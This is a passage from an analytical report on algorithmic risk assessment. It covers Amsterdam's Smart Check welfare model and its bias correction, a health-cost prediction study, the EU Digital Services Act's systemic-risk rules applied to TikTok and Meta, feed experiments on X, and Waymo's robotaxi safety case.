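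*Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026), a simulation study, finds that reweighting most harms small groups with a higher underlying rate of whatever the model predicts. It also finds that measures of parity and overall accuracy do not reveal these harms, and recommends comparing each group's error rates before and after reweighting.

The correction worked on the measure the city had chosen. Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same false positive share, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The bias against men remained because nobody had tried to correct it. In its register entry, the city stated that the model treated groups more equally than current practice "on almost all sensitive characteristics". The entry still listed this as an advantage when the city last changed it in September 2025, two years after the model went out of use.

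### The pilot

In 2023, the city tested the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications. The pilot ran from April to July or August according to city documents, and from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports. An enforcement officer still checked each application the model flagged, but the model had replaced the caseworkers' first selection, so the city could no longer compare the model's choices with the caseworkers' on the same applications.

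The bias returned in the opposite direction. Women were 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged than men, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. The model was supposed to reduce investigations but increased them, and it was barely better than caseworkers at finding applications that warranted investigation.

The city's research website, openresearch.amsterdam, reports instead that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The claim of fewer false positives is hard to reconcile with Lighthouse Reports' account. If investigations rose and the share that found something barely changed, the number of needless investigations must have risen too. Lighthouse Reports is more convincing here because it published the underlying counts, which the city had supplied, while the website gives only a summary.

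The accounts may disagree less about bias than they seem to, because a 22% difference in a small pilot can be due to chance. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, or 80 men and 98 women. In groups of this size, chance often produces a gap of 18 people. But if the model wrongly flagged 30% of the men and 36.6% of the women, the same relative difference would be a gap of 53 people, which chance would rarely produce.

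At the lower rates, the city would have needed about 3,200 applicants of each sex to have a good chance of detecting such a difference. At roughly 400 applications a month, reaching that number would have taken about another year of testing. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months. He conceded that the city could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating.

In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the project. He had been required to prevent unintended discrimination with certainty. No pilot could have met that condition, because a larger sample makes a hidden bias less likely but never rules it out. It would have been more useful for the city to decide in advance how large a difference it would tolerate, for which groups, and how many applications it needed to detect a difference of that size. Stopping was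 still easy to justify, because the model found no more errors than caseworkers did. The city council agreed with the decision a few months later.

### Why a correction can fail in use

Problem cases were much more common in the training data than among incoming applications. Suppose a model catches 60% of problem cases and wrongly flags 30% of the rest. If half of 1,000 people are problem cases, it flags 300 people correctly and 150 wrongly, so a third of its flags are wrong. If only 7% are problem cases, it flags 42 correctly and 279 wrongly, so 87% of its flags are wrong. Lighthouse Reports suspects that the threshold of 0.56 was too low for real applicants, which the city could have fixed by raising it.

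The same change can undo a correction for bias. In the earlier example, the city equalised the false positive share at 13.7%, which left false positive rates of 26% for Dutch applicants and 34% for non-Dutch ones. If those rates stayed the same but only 7% of each group needed investigating, the same model would wrongly flag 24% of all Dutch applicants and 32% of all non-Dutch ones. This cannot fully explain Amsterdam's results, because it would have disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants, and in the pilot Dutch applicants were worse off. Lighthouse Reports calls this reversal harder to explain than the excess of flags.

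Labels from earlier investigations are also a problem because they cover only the people investigators had chosen to examine, not applicants who never attracted attention. The pilot had a similar gap because staff looked most closely at the applications the model flagged and could easily miss errors in the others.

The investigators may also have affected the measured bias. In the pilot, the model wrongly flagged more women and more Dutch nationals, as the caseworkers did. If investigators clear these groups more readily, any selection method will seem to flag too many of them. But experts also judged the flags in the earlier test, which showed the opposite pattern, so this is only a possibility.

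A better pilot could have dealt with some of these problems. The city could have had caseworkers and the model independently select from the same applications, and had investigators examine every flagged application without knowing whether the caseworkers or the model had flagged it. Adding a small random sample of unflagged applications would have revealed what both missed, though it would also have meant investigating people whom nobody suspected of anything. A city can reduce that burden by ensuring that these investigations have no consequences, as with the re-investigations in the earlier test.

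The journalists at Lighthouse Reports had to trust city officials to run their audit tests, because privacy law kept the city from sharing individual records. The officials ran the tests and returned totals, but they could not recreate the original split between training and test data, and their new figures for the reweighted model did not quite match the city's published bias report. Lighthouse Reports saw no sign of manipulation, but an engineer would hesitate to include a test result in a safety case without being able to reproduce it.

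### Changing what the model predicts

An American health study had more success, at least on paper, by changing what a model predicted. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial model that hospitals used to choose patients for extra care, such as more appointments and a dedicated nurse. The model did not use race. It predicted each patient's future medical costs, and hospitals treated high predicted costs as a sign of high need.

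Cost was a poor proxy for need. Care for Black patients cost on average $1,801 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because Black patients had less access to care. The model predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so testing its accuracy would have shown no problem. But at the score that automatically qualified a patient for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8. In a simulation that removed this gap, Black patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5% of those who qualified.

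Obermeyer and colleagues then worked with the manufacturer on a model that predicted a combination of health and cost. In a national dataset of about 3.7 million patients, they counted how many more chronic illnesses Black patients had than white patients with the same scores. The excess fell by 84%, from 48,772 to 7,758.

Amsterdam's reweighting changed how much each case counted but kept the doubtful label. The health researchers were able to replace their label because hospital records contained a better one, though even that is imperfect, since a patient who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses. Amsterdam had no ready alternative, and to get one it would have had to investigate a random sample of applications, all by the same standard.

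The 84% was also calculated from stored records, like Amsterdam's encouraging figures before the pilot. It does not measure how many more Black patients received a nurse's help or whether their health improved.

After the study appeared, regulators in New York wrote to UnitedHealth, whose subsidiary Optum made the model, asking it to show that the model did not discriminate or stop using it. In 2021 Obermeyer and other researchers published *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, a guide for organisations on checking for bias by comparing what a model should predict with what it does predict. A US federal rule of 2024 banned discrimination through tools that support decisions about patients. It also required healthcare providers to look for tools that use race, sex, age or similar characteristics as inputs. A search for tools that use race would have missed the cost model, which did not have race as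 an input.

### Whether to build it at all

Amsterdam's Participation Council, a body of up to 15 welfare clients, advocates and other representatives, had advised against Smart Check about a year before the pilot. City staff presented the plan to the council in late 2021. In March 2022, after two more meetings, the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and "should be discontinued". It considered age a discriminatory risk factor and objected to the lack of democratic control. Its broadest argument was that analysing everyone's personal data was disproportionate when only around 3% of applications were fraudulent.

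The city acted on the specific complaints by removing age and other variables and taking more care to show that it was using personal data responsibly. It did not accept the main objection, arguing that better selection would be more proportionate because fewer people would be investigated needlessly. De Koning doubted that the council would ever have agreed, and told the journalists that there was "too much emotion in that group" about the benefits system. That seems unfair, because the council had made a written argument about proportionality. The city council has since withdrawn the bylaw that established the body (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024).

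Hans de Zwart, a digital rights researcher who advised the city, also wanted it to stop. He argued that reweighting by nationality could leave a bias against, say, women with a migration background, and that correcting that bias could leave another against such women in certain neighbourhoods. The pilot's size supports his concern. If such a group made up a tenth of the pilot, it would have about 160 members. At a wrongful-flag rate of 10%, the city should expect 16 wrongful flags, but chance alone could produce about 9 to 23, so only a very large bias would stand out. In November 2023 de Zwart told the city that it had not shown enough need for the model to justify the risk of automating unequal treatment.

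Amnesty International (2026) goes furthest, wanting governments to ban risk profiling in social security, policing and migration. Its researcher Alexander Laufer thinks a risk-profiling algorithm cannot be neutral because data about people are never objective. Van Trigt (2026), in *Amnesty International*, adds that there is strikingly little evidence that such systems work.

Caseworkers aren't neutral either. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that stopping Smart Check meant returning to a process the city had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, asked why AI should meet a higher standard than people, whose bias nobody had tried to correct. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council agreed that the existing process discriminated and said her group had always maintained this. Amsterdam promised a report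 on its caseworkers' biases but repeatedly postponed it.

Bias can also arise after cases are selected. The fraud unit of UWV, the Dutch agency for unemployment benefits, fined people with non-Dutch surnames more often and more harshly, according to an internal analysis described in *Minister seeks inquiry into benefit fines for non-Dutch surnames* (Gore-Langton, 2026). Refusing to use a selection model would not change how an agency sets its fines.

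This reply shows that the caseworkers' process needs attention, but it is a weak argument for a model that performed no better. The model would have applied one pattern of error to every application in the city, whereas caseworkers' errors vary at least somewhat. But the city could measure and adjust the model far more easily than its staff's habits. A total ban would also prevent a city from using a model that a proper pilot had shown to be fairer than its caseworkers.

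Hilde Weerts, a computer scientist in Eindhoven who studied the question for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, is between the two camps. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, she says a careful system should be possible in some cases. But fairness measures can show only that a difference exists and how large it is, and deciding whether there is a good reason for it requires a separate judgement. She also doubts that such systems are worth the cost of building and maintaining them properly, and suggests that preventing fraud might be better.

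Amsterdam estimated its own spending at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. If the projected savings of €2.4 million a year had been real, the model would have paid for itself within three months, before running costs. The cost was therefore not a strong reason to reject the project at the start. Elisabeth IJmker, a member of the city council, asked what else the city could have done with the money, such as hiring more people to contact residents in person.

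She and her colleagues had little chance to raise this in time. They learned of the project in March 2023, the month the pilot was due to begin and more than three years after design work had started. The Participation Council first saw the plan about two years into the design work. By then the city had a team and a working model, and the consultation was mostly about how to improve it. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026) advises American states to decide whether to use AI for a task before discussing how. For Amsterdam, that would have meant asking in 2019 whether simpler forms or more help with paperwork could prevent the errors, and who had the power to reject the project.

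De Zwart suggested a different use for prediction, finding people who are entitled to welfare but do not apply. A mistake would then usually lead to an unnecessary letter rather than an investigation. But predictions intended to help people can still carry risks. Since 2022, the Dutch benefits office at the centre of the childcare scandal has used a model to find parents who may face large repayments and offer them personal support. More than 1,800 parents had accepted by June 2024, according to Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026). In May 2025, the national audit office found that colleagues responsible for detecting abuse could read the notes from the support conversations.

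## Large online platforms: harms that fall on society as a whole

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce harms to society as a whole, such as a feed making a country's politics more hostile or many teenagers slightly unhappier. The requirement applies even though a social media company has no list of the people harmed in these ways, whereas Amsterdam could count the people its model wrongly flagged.

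### Small effects on many people

A recommender system chooses and orders the posts or videos in a feed, usually by learning what keeps each user's attention. A single post rarely matters much.

Suppose 10 million people vote in an election that candidate A would win by 5,040,000 votes to 4,960,000. A platform's feed gives slightly more prominence to posts that favour candidate B, and 50,000 people, one voter in 200, switch from A to B. B now wins by 20,000 votes. None of the 50,000 can tell that the feed changed their minds, and most are probably content with their choice. Any harm here is to the fairness of the election, and it also falls on people who have never used the platform.

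FMEA is little help here because no part failed. STPA can deal with a system that works as designed, but it still needs feedback about the loss, which is very hard to get. To have an 80% chance of detecting a half-point change in A's share of the vote, researchers would need about 157,000 people with the altered feed and as many without it. Even then they would miss indirect effects. If politicians adopt a harsher tone because it does well online, both groups hear it, so comparing them would not reveal the effect.

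Romania's constitutional court annulled a presidential election in December 2024. TikTok had reportedly amplified content favouring the candidate Călin Georgescu, and the intelligence services had alleged cyberattacks and influence operations. The European Commission then opened proceedings against TikTok over its recommender system and political advertising policies, according to EFF, an American digital rights group. Even when investigators can trace such a campaign, they cannot measure how many votes it changed.

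Harm to mental health does have individual victims, but its cause is still hard to establish. A teenager may feel worse after watching hundreds of videos about loneliness, but the platform may also have shown them those videos because they already felt lonely.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

The duties apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population, according to the European Board for Digital Services' *Report on systemic risks and mitigations* (2026). Under Article 34 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2022), these companies must assess the "systemic risks" that arise from the design, functioning or use of their services. They must do so every year, and also before they launch a feature that is likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The article names four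 groups of risk:

- the spread of illegal content;
- negative effects on fundamental rights;
- negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security;
- negative effects relating to gender-based violence, public health, children, and people's physical and mental well-being.

A company must consider the severity and probability of each risk, and how its recommender system influences that risk. The law gives no scale for severity or probability, but its preamble suggests considering how many people an impact could affect, whether it is irreversible, and how hard it would be to restore the earlier situation. These questions resemble the UN criteria of scope and irremediable character, and they suit societal harms better than a count of injuries would. As with the AI Act, lawmakers did not say how much residual risk is acceptable.

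Article 35 requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" mitigations. The options include changing the interface, testing and adapting the recommender system, changing content rules or how moderators enforce them, adding parental controls, running awareness campaigns, and labelling deepfakes. An engineer who follows ISO/IEC would consider redesigning the feed before writing a leaflet about healthy screen time. Article 35 does not rank the options this way, but a regulator can still reject a leaflet as ineffective.

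Article 37 also requires the platform to pay for a yearly independent audit. The auditor must not have sold the company related services in the previous year, and the fee must not depend on the result. If the auditor's opinion is less than fully positive, the platform has a month to set out how it will respond to the recommendations, and must justify any it does not follow.

### How TikTok rated its own feed

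TikTok's 2025 risk report groups risks into four categories: illegal content, youth safety and online engagement, misinformation and civic integrity, and fundamental rights. TikTok treats its main "For You" feed as a risk that cuts across all four. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines the report's discussion of "Concentrated Content", TikTok's term for repeated videos on one theme. TikTok acknowledges that recommendations based on past behaviour can narrow what people see, and that repeated viewing can harm well-being even when every video complies with its rules.

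TikTok rates this risk only as part of a group called "Online Engagement Risks", which also includes extended use, social comparison and dangerous online challenges. It rates the group's severity as Medium-High and its probability as Likely. The overall risk is Medium-High before mitigation and Medium afterwards.

One set of ratings therefore covers both a 13-year-old who copies a dangerous stunt and an adult who envies other people's holidays. The stunt could kill the child, but the envy is far more common, so it is unclear which case the severity and probability ratings each describe. The assessors of the toy Purrble faced a similar problem and wrote "L/M/H", which at least showed that the answer varied.

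TikTok mitigates repeated videos mainly through "dispersion", which means its system avoids recommending a series of similar videos on certain themes, such as diets that are extreme but within the rules. The report does not specify how many similar videos are too many. TikTok writes only that it "adjusts risk tolerance based on the latest information".

As evidence for the Medium rating, TikTok reports that between July 2024 and March 2025 it removed 20,766 videos under its policy on suicide and self-harm and 57,325 under its policy on dangerous activities and challenges, all after user reports. Isola objects that dispersion applies to videos that break no rule, so removals cannot show whether it works. Removals are also ambiguous evidence of moderation, since a higher number could mean better enforcement or more harmful videos.

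TikTok also reports that 2,619,937 people in the EU had filtered out hashtags or keywords by March 2025. This is at most about 6% of TikTok's EU users, because the DSA's duties apply only above 45 million users. The figure does not measure whether the filter improved their feeds.

A better test would compare how often users receive a long run of videos on one theme with and without dispersion. TikTok seems to have had the means to do this. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) describes an internal review, reported by Bloomberg, of a control group of about 10% of users from whom TikTok withheld design changes intended to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. The group included a 16-year-old American who took his own life in February 2022 after viewing a stream of content about sadness and suicide.

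Using a control group is the most reliable way to find out whether a mitigation works. But medical researchers who withhold a promising treatment normally need the participants' consent, and they stop the trial once the benefit is clear. A platform that withholds a mitigation from some children to test it, without asking them or their parents, may wrong every child in the test, including those who come to no harm.

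The changes between the 2024 and 2025 reports were modest. TikTok added some statistics and described new tools, including "Manage Topics", which lets users adjust their feed, and "Time Away", which lets parents block the app at set times. These tools work only if users or parents choose to use them.

### A limit on mitigation

*Measuring Risk* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026) compares the European risk reports with documents from American lawsuits, which show how TikTok evaluated an earlier set of tools. It describes internal messages in which TikTok's leadership accepted screen-time tools for minors and heavy users on condition that the tools cut these users' time on the app by no more than 5%. The most active tenth of users aged 13 to 17 spent over 242 minutes a day on the app, so the limit for them would be a cut of about 12 minutes. In tests, the tools reduced minors' use by about 10 minutes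 on weekdays and 15 at weekends.

The tools therefore had some effect, but TikTok had decided in advance how much effect it would tolerate. Under ALARP, the size of the risk determines how much cost a company must accept. TikTok did almost the reverse: it limited the cost first, apparently without relating the limit to the size of the harm. An employee's comment on the tests mentioned possible losses of advertising revenue.

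The documents are mostly undated, concern American users, and come largely from the plaintiffs' side of cases in which the companies have not yet presented all their evidence. Some figures also need careful reading. One expert report counts 10 million users who spend more than six hours a day on TikTok, and Chapman and Steinberg presume that these are American minors. TikTok called this level of use "objective harmful usage" and placed it at the 99th percentile. If 10 million people are the top 1%, the whole group has a billion members, who cannot all be American minors.

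### What the audits add

An audit under the DSA consists of many separate judgements. The auditor of X (2025), for example, set out test procedures and reached a conclusion for each applicable part of an article. According to KPMG's *2024 DSA Audit Reports Benchmark* (2026), 79% of such conclusions across the platforms were positive in the second yearly round, 15% were positive with comments and 6% were negative, down from 11% negative in the first round.

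The overall opinions look much worse. KPMG, which treats Facebook and Instagram separately, counts 19 negative opinions, one positive (for the pornography site Stripchat) and one positive with comments (for Snapchat). By elimination, the overall opinion on TikTok was negative.

The difference arises because a single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. If an auditor examined 50 obligations and each had an independent 6% chance of a negative conclusion, the platform would receive a negative opinion more than 95% of the time. Failing to provide a proper complaints form could also lead to the same opinion as failing to protect children, so readers can learn little from the overall opinion about how well a company controls its recommender system.

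The conclusions on individual articles are more informative, but KPMG notes that open Commission investigations limited what the auditors could conclude, which leaves gaps where a regulator already has doubts. An auditor can also confirm that a company followed a reasonable procedure for rating its risks without establishing that "Medium" is the right rating. An auditor of societal risk has no independent record of the harm, whereas a financial auditor can compare the accounts with bank statements.

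### The Commission's findings

In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily concluded that infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the personalised feed made TikTok addictive. According to *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), TikTok had disregarded important signs of compulsive use, such as how often people open the app and how long minors use it at night. The American documents suggest that the company knew how to measure night-time use by minors. In one internal study, 19% of users aged 13 to 15, and 25% of those aged 16 and 17, were active between midnight and 5 a.m.

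The Commission also thought that the time limits were too easy to dismiss and that parental controls required too much time and skill. It suggested disabling infinite scroll over time, introducing effective breaks, including at night, and adapting the recommender system. These changes would move from instructing users towards removing the hazard by design, which engineers prefer.

In July 2026 the Commission reached similar preliminary findings about Facebook and Instagram. It wants their owner, Meta, to disable autoplay and infinite scroll, and could fine the company up to $12 billion, according to *EU: Meta's autoplay and infinite scroll breach the DSA* (Stanciuc, 2026). That month the Commission also objected to TikTok's account settings for minors, which can let strangers contact them.

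The European Commission's November 2026 preliminary finding against TikTok concerns the "rabbit hole effect", in which the feed keeps recommending more of whatever a user has watched. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* gives content about sadness, isolation and body image as examples. Martin reports that investigators deliberately chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules. They analysed about 20,000 with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and system design experts. They concluded that dispersion was ineffective, refreshing the feed helped only briefly, and tapping "not interested" stopped working after a while. The Commission wants recommendations to follow what users say they want instead of signals such as watch time.

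This approach treats the sequence of videos as the hazard, so investigators don't have to find a single harmful video. They can also test the mitigation by counting how many similar videos follow the first. Linking those counts to depression or self-harm requires further evidence. Officials understandably keep the test methods secret so that platforms cannot adapt to them, but this prevents outside researchers from checking the results. TikTok can examine the evidence and reply before the Commission decides. It has called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026).

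None of these findings was final when the Commission announced it. The Commission had fined X €120 million in December 2025 for a misleading blue checkmark, an inadequate advertising archive and obstacles to researchers. That fine did not concern how X assessed or reduced systemic risks.

### Experiments on real feeds

According to *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025), from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, researchers can learn more about cause and effect by changing feeds at random, but this has usually required the platform's cooperation, which is rare. Two recent experiments on X were run without it.

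Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, published in *Science* in 2025, used a browser extension that reordered participants' feeds as they loaded. A language model scored political posts for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices. Posts that expressed at least four counted as polarising. The experiment ran before the 2024 presidential election with 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans. After three days without changes, the extension spent seven days moving polarising posts down for some participants and adding more for others. Control groups kept their normal feeds.

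Participants then rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer polarising posts were 2.11 points warmer than their control group (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), and those who saw more were 2.48 points colder (0.17 to 4.79). Piccardi and colleagues compare these shifts to about three years of change in American public opinion. But the lower ends of both intervals are close to zero, and the study does not show how long the effect lasts because the final survey came the day after the experiment. Participants felt less angry and sad while using the reduced feed, but this difference had disappeared by the final survey.

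*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested X's own algorithm in summer 2023 by randomly assigning American users to the algorithmic feed or a chronological one. The chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a person follows, newest first. After about seven weeks, 4,965 people completed the final survey. The table gives the effects in percentage points.

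| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Giving priority to issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 (not significant) |
| Considering the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 (not significant) |
| Having a negative view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 (not significant) |
| Following a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 (not significant) |

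Switching the algorithm on made people's answers 0.12 standard deviations more conservative on an index of all the questions about policy and current events. It did not significantly change which party they supported or how they felt about the other party. The result on feelings toward the other party does not contradict the browser experiment, because that experiment changed only the amount of hostile content, while this one changed the whole feed.

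Gauthier and colleagues explain the difference between the two columns partly by the accounts people followed. While the algorithm was on, people began to follow conservative activists it recommended, and they kept following them after it was switched off. This might also explain why an earlier experiment found no effect on polarisation or political attitudes when academics working with Meta replaced Facebook and Instagram users' algorithmic feeds with chronological ones during the 2020 American election. The lack of improvement doesn't show that the algorithms had never done harm, since their effects may have persisted after they were removed. The difference between the columns might also arise because people who had chosen the chronological feed, about a quarter of the participants, respond differently from the rest.

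If the explanation is right, it matters for judging severity, because an effect that outlasts its cause is less reversible than it first appears. A platform could switch to a harmless feed and still have residual risk from the accounts its users already follow.

### From an effect to a harm

The experiments measure changes in opinion, but whether those changes are harmful is a separate judgement. A shift towards conservative or liberal priorities is not a harm in itself. It is more troubling that one company's ranking can change people's opinions without their noticing. In the browser experiment, 74% of participants reported no change to their experience on X. The objection is then closer to saying that people have been wronged, or that a private company has too much power, than that they have been harmed, and it would apply whichever side benefited.

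Colder feelings towards the other party are easier to regard as harmful, but nobody knows how many points of change on the feeling thermometer would make political violence or a dysfunctional parliament more likely. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist in Rome, told Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that a two-point shift is meaningful in polarisation research. An assessor still cannot tell from this whether to rate the severity as medium or high.

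The browser experiment is more encouraging about mitigation, because moving hostile posts down had no significant effect on how long people used X or how often they shared and liked posts. A larger study might find a small effect, though, and switching on X's algorithm did increase engagement in the other experiment. The measure would also limit users' freedom of expression, since software would demote lawful political opinions according to someone's definition of an antidemocratic attitude. The DSA lists harm to fundamental rights as well as harm to public debate, so a platform would have to assess both.

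### Companies that assess risks they profit from

The law firm Slaughter and May describes Articles 34 and 35 as relying on "self-incrimination". A company must explain why its service is dangerous, and the Commission then decides whether the company has done enough. In a client briefing, the firm points out that this is an unusual demand on businesses whose main commercial incentive is to increase engagement, and argues that lawmakers should at least have defined the risks clearly.

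The platforms can fairly object that the standard is unclear. A factory owner in Britain can look up HSE's limit for the yearly risk of death, but TikTok has no such limit for how many sad videos in a row are tolerable. Companies may also decide to write less in their risk assessments after seeing that TikTok's own had identified some of the Commission's concerns. Dobbe's account of safety culture requires that people can report problems without fear, which is difficult when the same report can support a fine. But an unclear standard is a poor excuse for offering removal figures as evidence about videos that nobody removed. TikTok also rejects the February findings themselves, calling them "categorically false and entirely meritless", according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*.

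Audits are one answer to the conflict of interest, with the limits described above, and giving outside researchers access to data is another. Although a researcher can build a browser extension for a thousand volunteers, only a platform's own records could show a half-point change in an election. The DSA gives researchers a right to some of this data, but in October 2025 the Commission took the preliminary view that Meta and TikTok did not provide adequate access (Bellissens, 2025, *European Commission preliminarily finds Meta and TikTok are failing*).

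Fines can reach 6% of a company's worldwide turnover. TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, reportedly hoped for revenue of up to $186 billion in 2025, so its maximum fine would be about $11 billion. A fine that large is enough to change a company's decisions if it expects to pay. But the Commission spent two and a half years developing how it investigates, and a platform keeps the revenue from an engaging feed in the meantime.

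So far, the yearly reports have improved little. *From First to Second Iteration*, a study by the civil society groups Liberties and EPD, finds no substantive progress in how the second round dealt with elections and public debate, and considers recommender systems the hardest part to assess. The European Board for Digital Services must also publish a yearly overview of the main risks. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026) criticises the first overview as largely "a descriptive compilation".

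Researchers also disagree about who should set the standard. Griffin, in *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act*, treats the whole process as a site of political conflict, partly over who gets to define a risk. *Making Systemic Risk Assessments Work* argues that the Commission should not define substantive standards, because guarantees of free expression bind it directly. Instead, it should set up a procedure for civil society to refine the standards over time. This would keep officials from deciding which opinions are harmful, but civil society groups can do little to refine the standards without the platforms' data.

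The Commission could require specific measurements without judging any opinion. For example, it could have every platform report how often users receive ten videos in a row on the same sensitive theme, with and without the mitigation, and separately for children and adults. Chapman and Steinberg similarly want risk reports to include the metrics and test results that companies already use internally. Companies would then be less able to choose flattering figures, though someone would still have to decide which themes are sensitive.

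In September 2026 the Commission proposed a more direct solution for children, the KIDS Act, which would prohibit platforms from relying only on engagement signals to recommend content to children. A regulator could enforce this rule without a severity rating from the company or proof that the feed had harmed a particular child. But lawmakers would be choosing the mitigation for every platform before anyone has shown in a published trial that children are better off with a feed based on what they say they want.

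## A robotaxi: the safety case and the ethics case compared

A company that runs driverless taxis can count its crashes, whereas a social media company cannot count the friendships or votes that its feed has affected. Safety engineers have long experience of arguing from evidence such as crash counts. But robotaxis also affect people in ways that crash reports don't cover, for example by filming pedestrians or taking work from taxi drivers. This section compares a conventional safety case with an ethics assurance case for the same kind of service to show where the two arguments differ.

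### How a safety case is put together

A safety case starts with a top claim about one system in one setting. Engineers divide that claim into sub-claims until each is specific enough to support with evidence. Many draw the result in Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram that researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s. The diagram shows the claims, the evidence, the definitions of terms, and the reasons the sub-claims together support the claim above them.

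Part of a case for a robotaxi service might look like this:

1. Top claim: the service poses no unreasonable risk.
2. Context: the cars drive on ordinary streets in one city, in a stated range of weather, and staff can assist them remotely.
3. Strategy: argue separately about each kind of hazard.
4. Sub-claim: the way the cars drive poses no unreasonable risk to pedestrians.
5. Acceptance criterion: the cars injure fewer pedestrians per million miles than human drivers do on the same streets.
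6. Evidence: simulations, trials on closed tracks and records from the road.

A critic can attack this argument at several points. The simulations may leave out children who run out from between parked cars, or the engineers may have missed a hazard. The criterion may also be too lenient, because the average for human drivers includes those who are drunk or looking at their phones.

### Waymo's safety argument

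*Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) describes how Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving car project, builds its safety case, but is not the case itself. According to the paper, the top claim of the safety case is "absence of unreasonable risk". The paper takes its definition from a car industry standard, under which a risk is unreasonable if people judge it "unacceptable in a certain context according to valid societal moral concepts". The safety case's top claim therefore depends on a moral judgement.

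The case covers the whole taxi service, including the staff who assist cars remotely or at the roadside. It divides hazards into those in the vehicle's hardware and computing, those in how it drives, and those in running the service, such as poor maintenance.

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists twelve criteria that Waymo uses to decide whether a new version is ready for the road. These are six of them.

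| Criterion | What Waymo examines | What it compares the results with |
|---|---|---|
| System safety | Faults, gaps in the design and predictable misuse | A risk target for each cause |
| Collision avoidance | Simulated conflicts that other road users start | A model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the road |
| Predicted collision risk | Real and simulated collisions per million miles, by severity | Adjusted crash rates for human drivers |
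| Impeded progress | Cars that stop, slow down or get stranded where they should not | Target rates |
| Traffic rules | Test results and monitoring on the road | Minimum scores and target rates |
| Vulnerable road users | Encounters with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists | Targets that depend on the context |

Under another criterion, reviewers consider how the cars perform in known scenarios that could cause serious injury and how often new ones still turn up.

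Waymo keeps the results separate because Favarò and colleagues think that nobody can yet combine such different risks into one score. This prevents a low overall crash rate from hiding poor performance in one type of encounter. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) similarly recommends both "global" criteria, which use statistics for the whole system, and criteria for particular scenarios.

The choice of criterion can change the result. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) lists several, including ALARP and a "positive risk balance", which requires a car to be statistically safer than human drivers. Suppose human drivers would injure 100 people and a robotaxi service injures 80. The service has a positive risk balance, but ALARP would still require its operator to fit an affordable sensor that prevented another 30 injuries.

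Favarò and colleagues leave out the numerical targets. They want industry and regulators to agree on minimum benchmarks, but only after settling which measures to use. Waymo (2025) also acknowledges that the industry has no consensus on how to build the case for deployment. Outsiders can therefore see what Waymo compares, but they cannot tell from the criteria how bad a result would have to be to stop a release.

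### The crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Los Angeles, San Francisco, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. The table compares its crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The figures in the first two rows are approximations calculated from Waymo's published rates and differences.

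| Type of crash | Human drivers (expected) | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Any injury | 1,023 | 182 | 82% |
| Injury, involving a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Injury, involving a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Injury, involving a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |
| Injury, between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Injury, one vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |

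The smallest improvement is in rear-end crashes. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so these can include crashes in which a human driver hit a robotaxi from behind.

Waymo produced the comparison, but it used crash reports that it must file with the US road safety regulator, and it publishes the report numbers so that others can repeat the analysis. The human figures come from police records. Waymo raises the human figure for injury crashes, but not for serious injuries, because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%. Waymo had only three serious-injury crashes, so chance has more effect on that comparison, but even nine, roughly the highest plausible number given the data, would be far below the human figure of 58.

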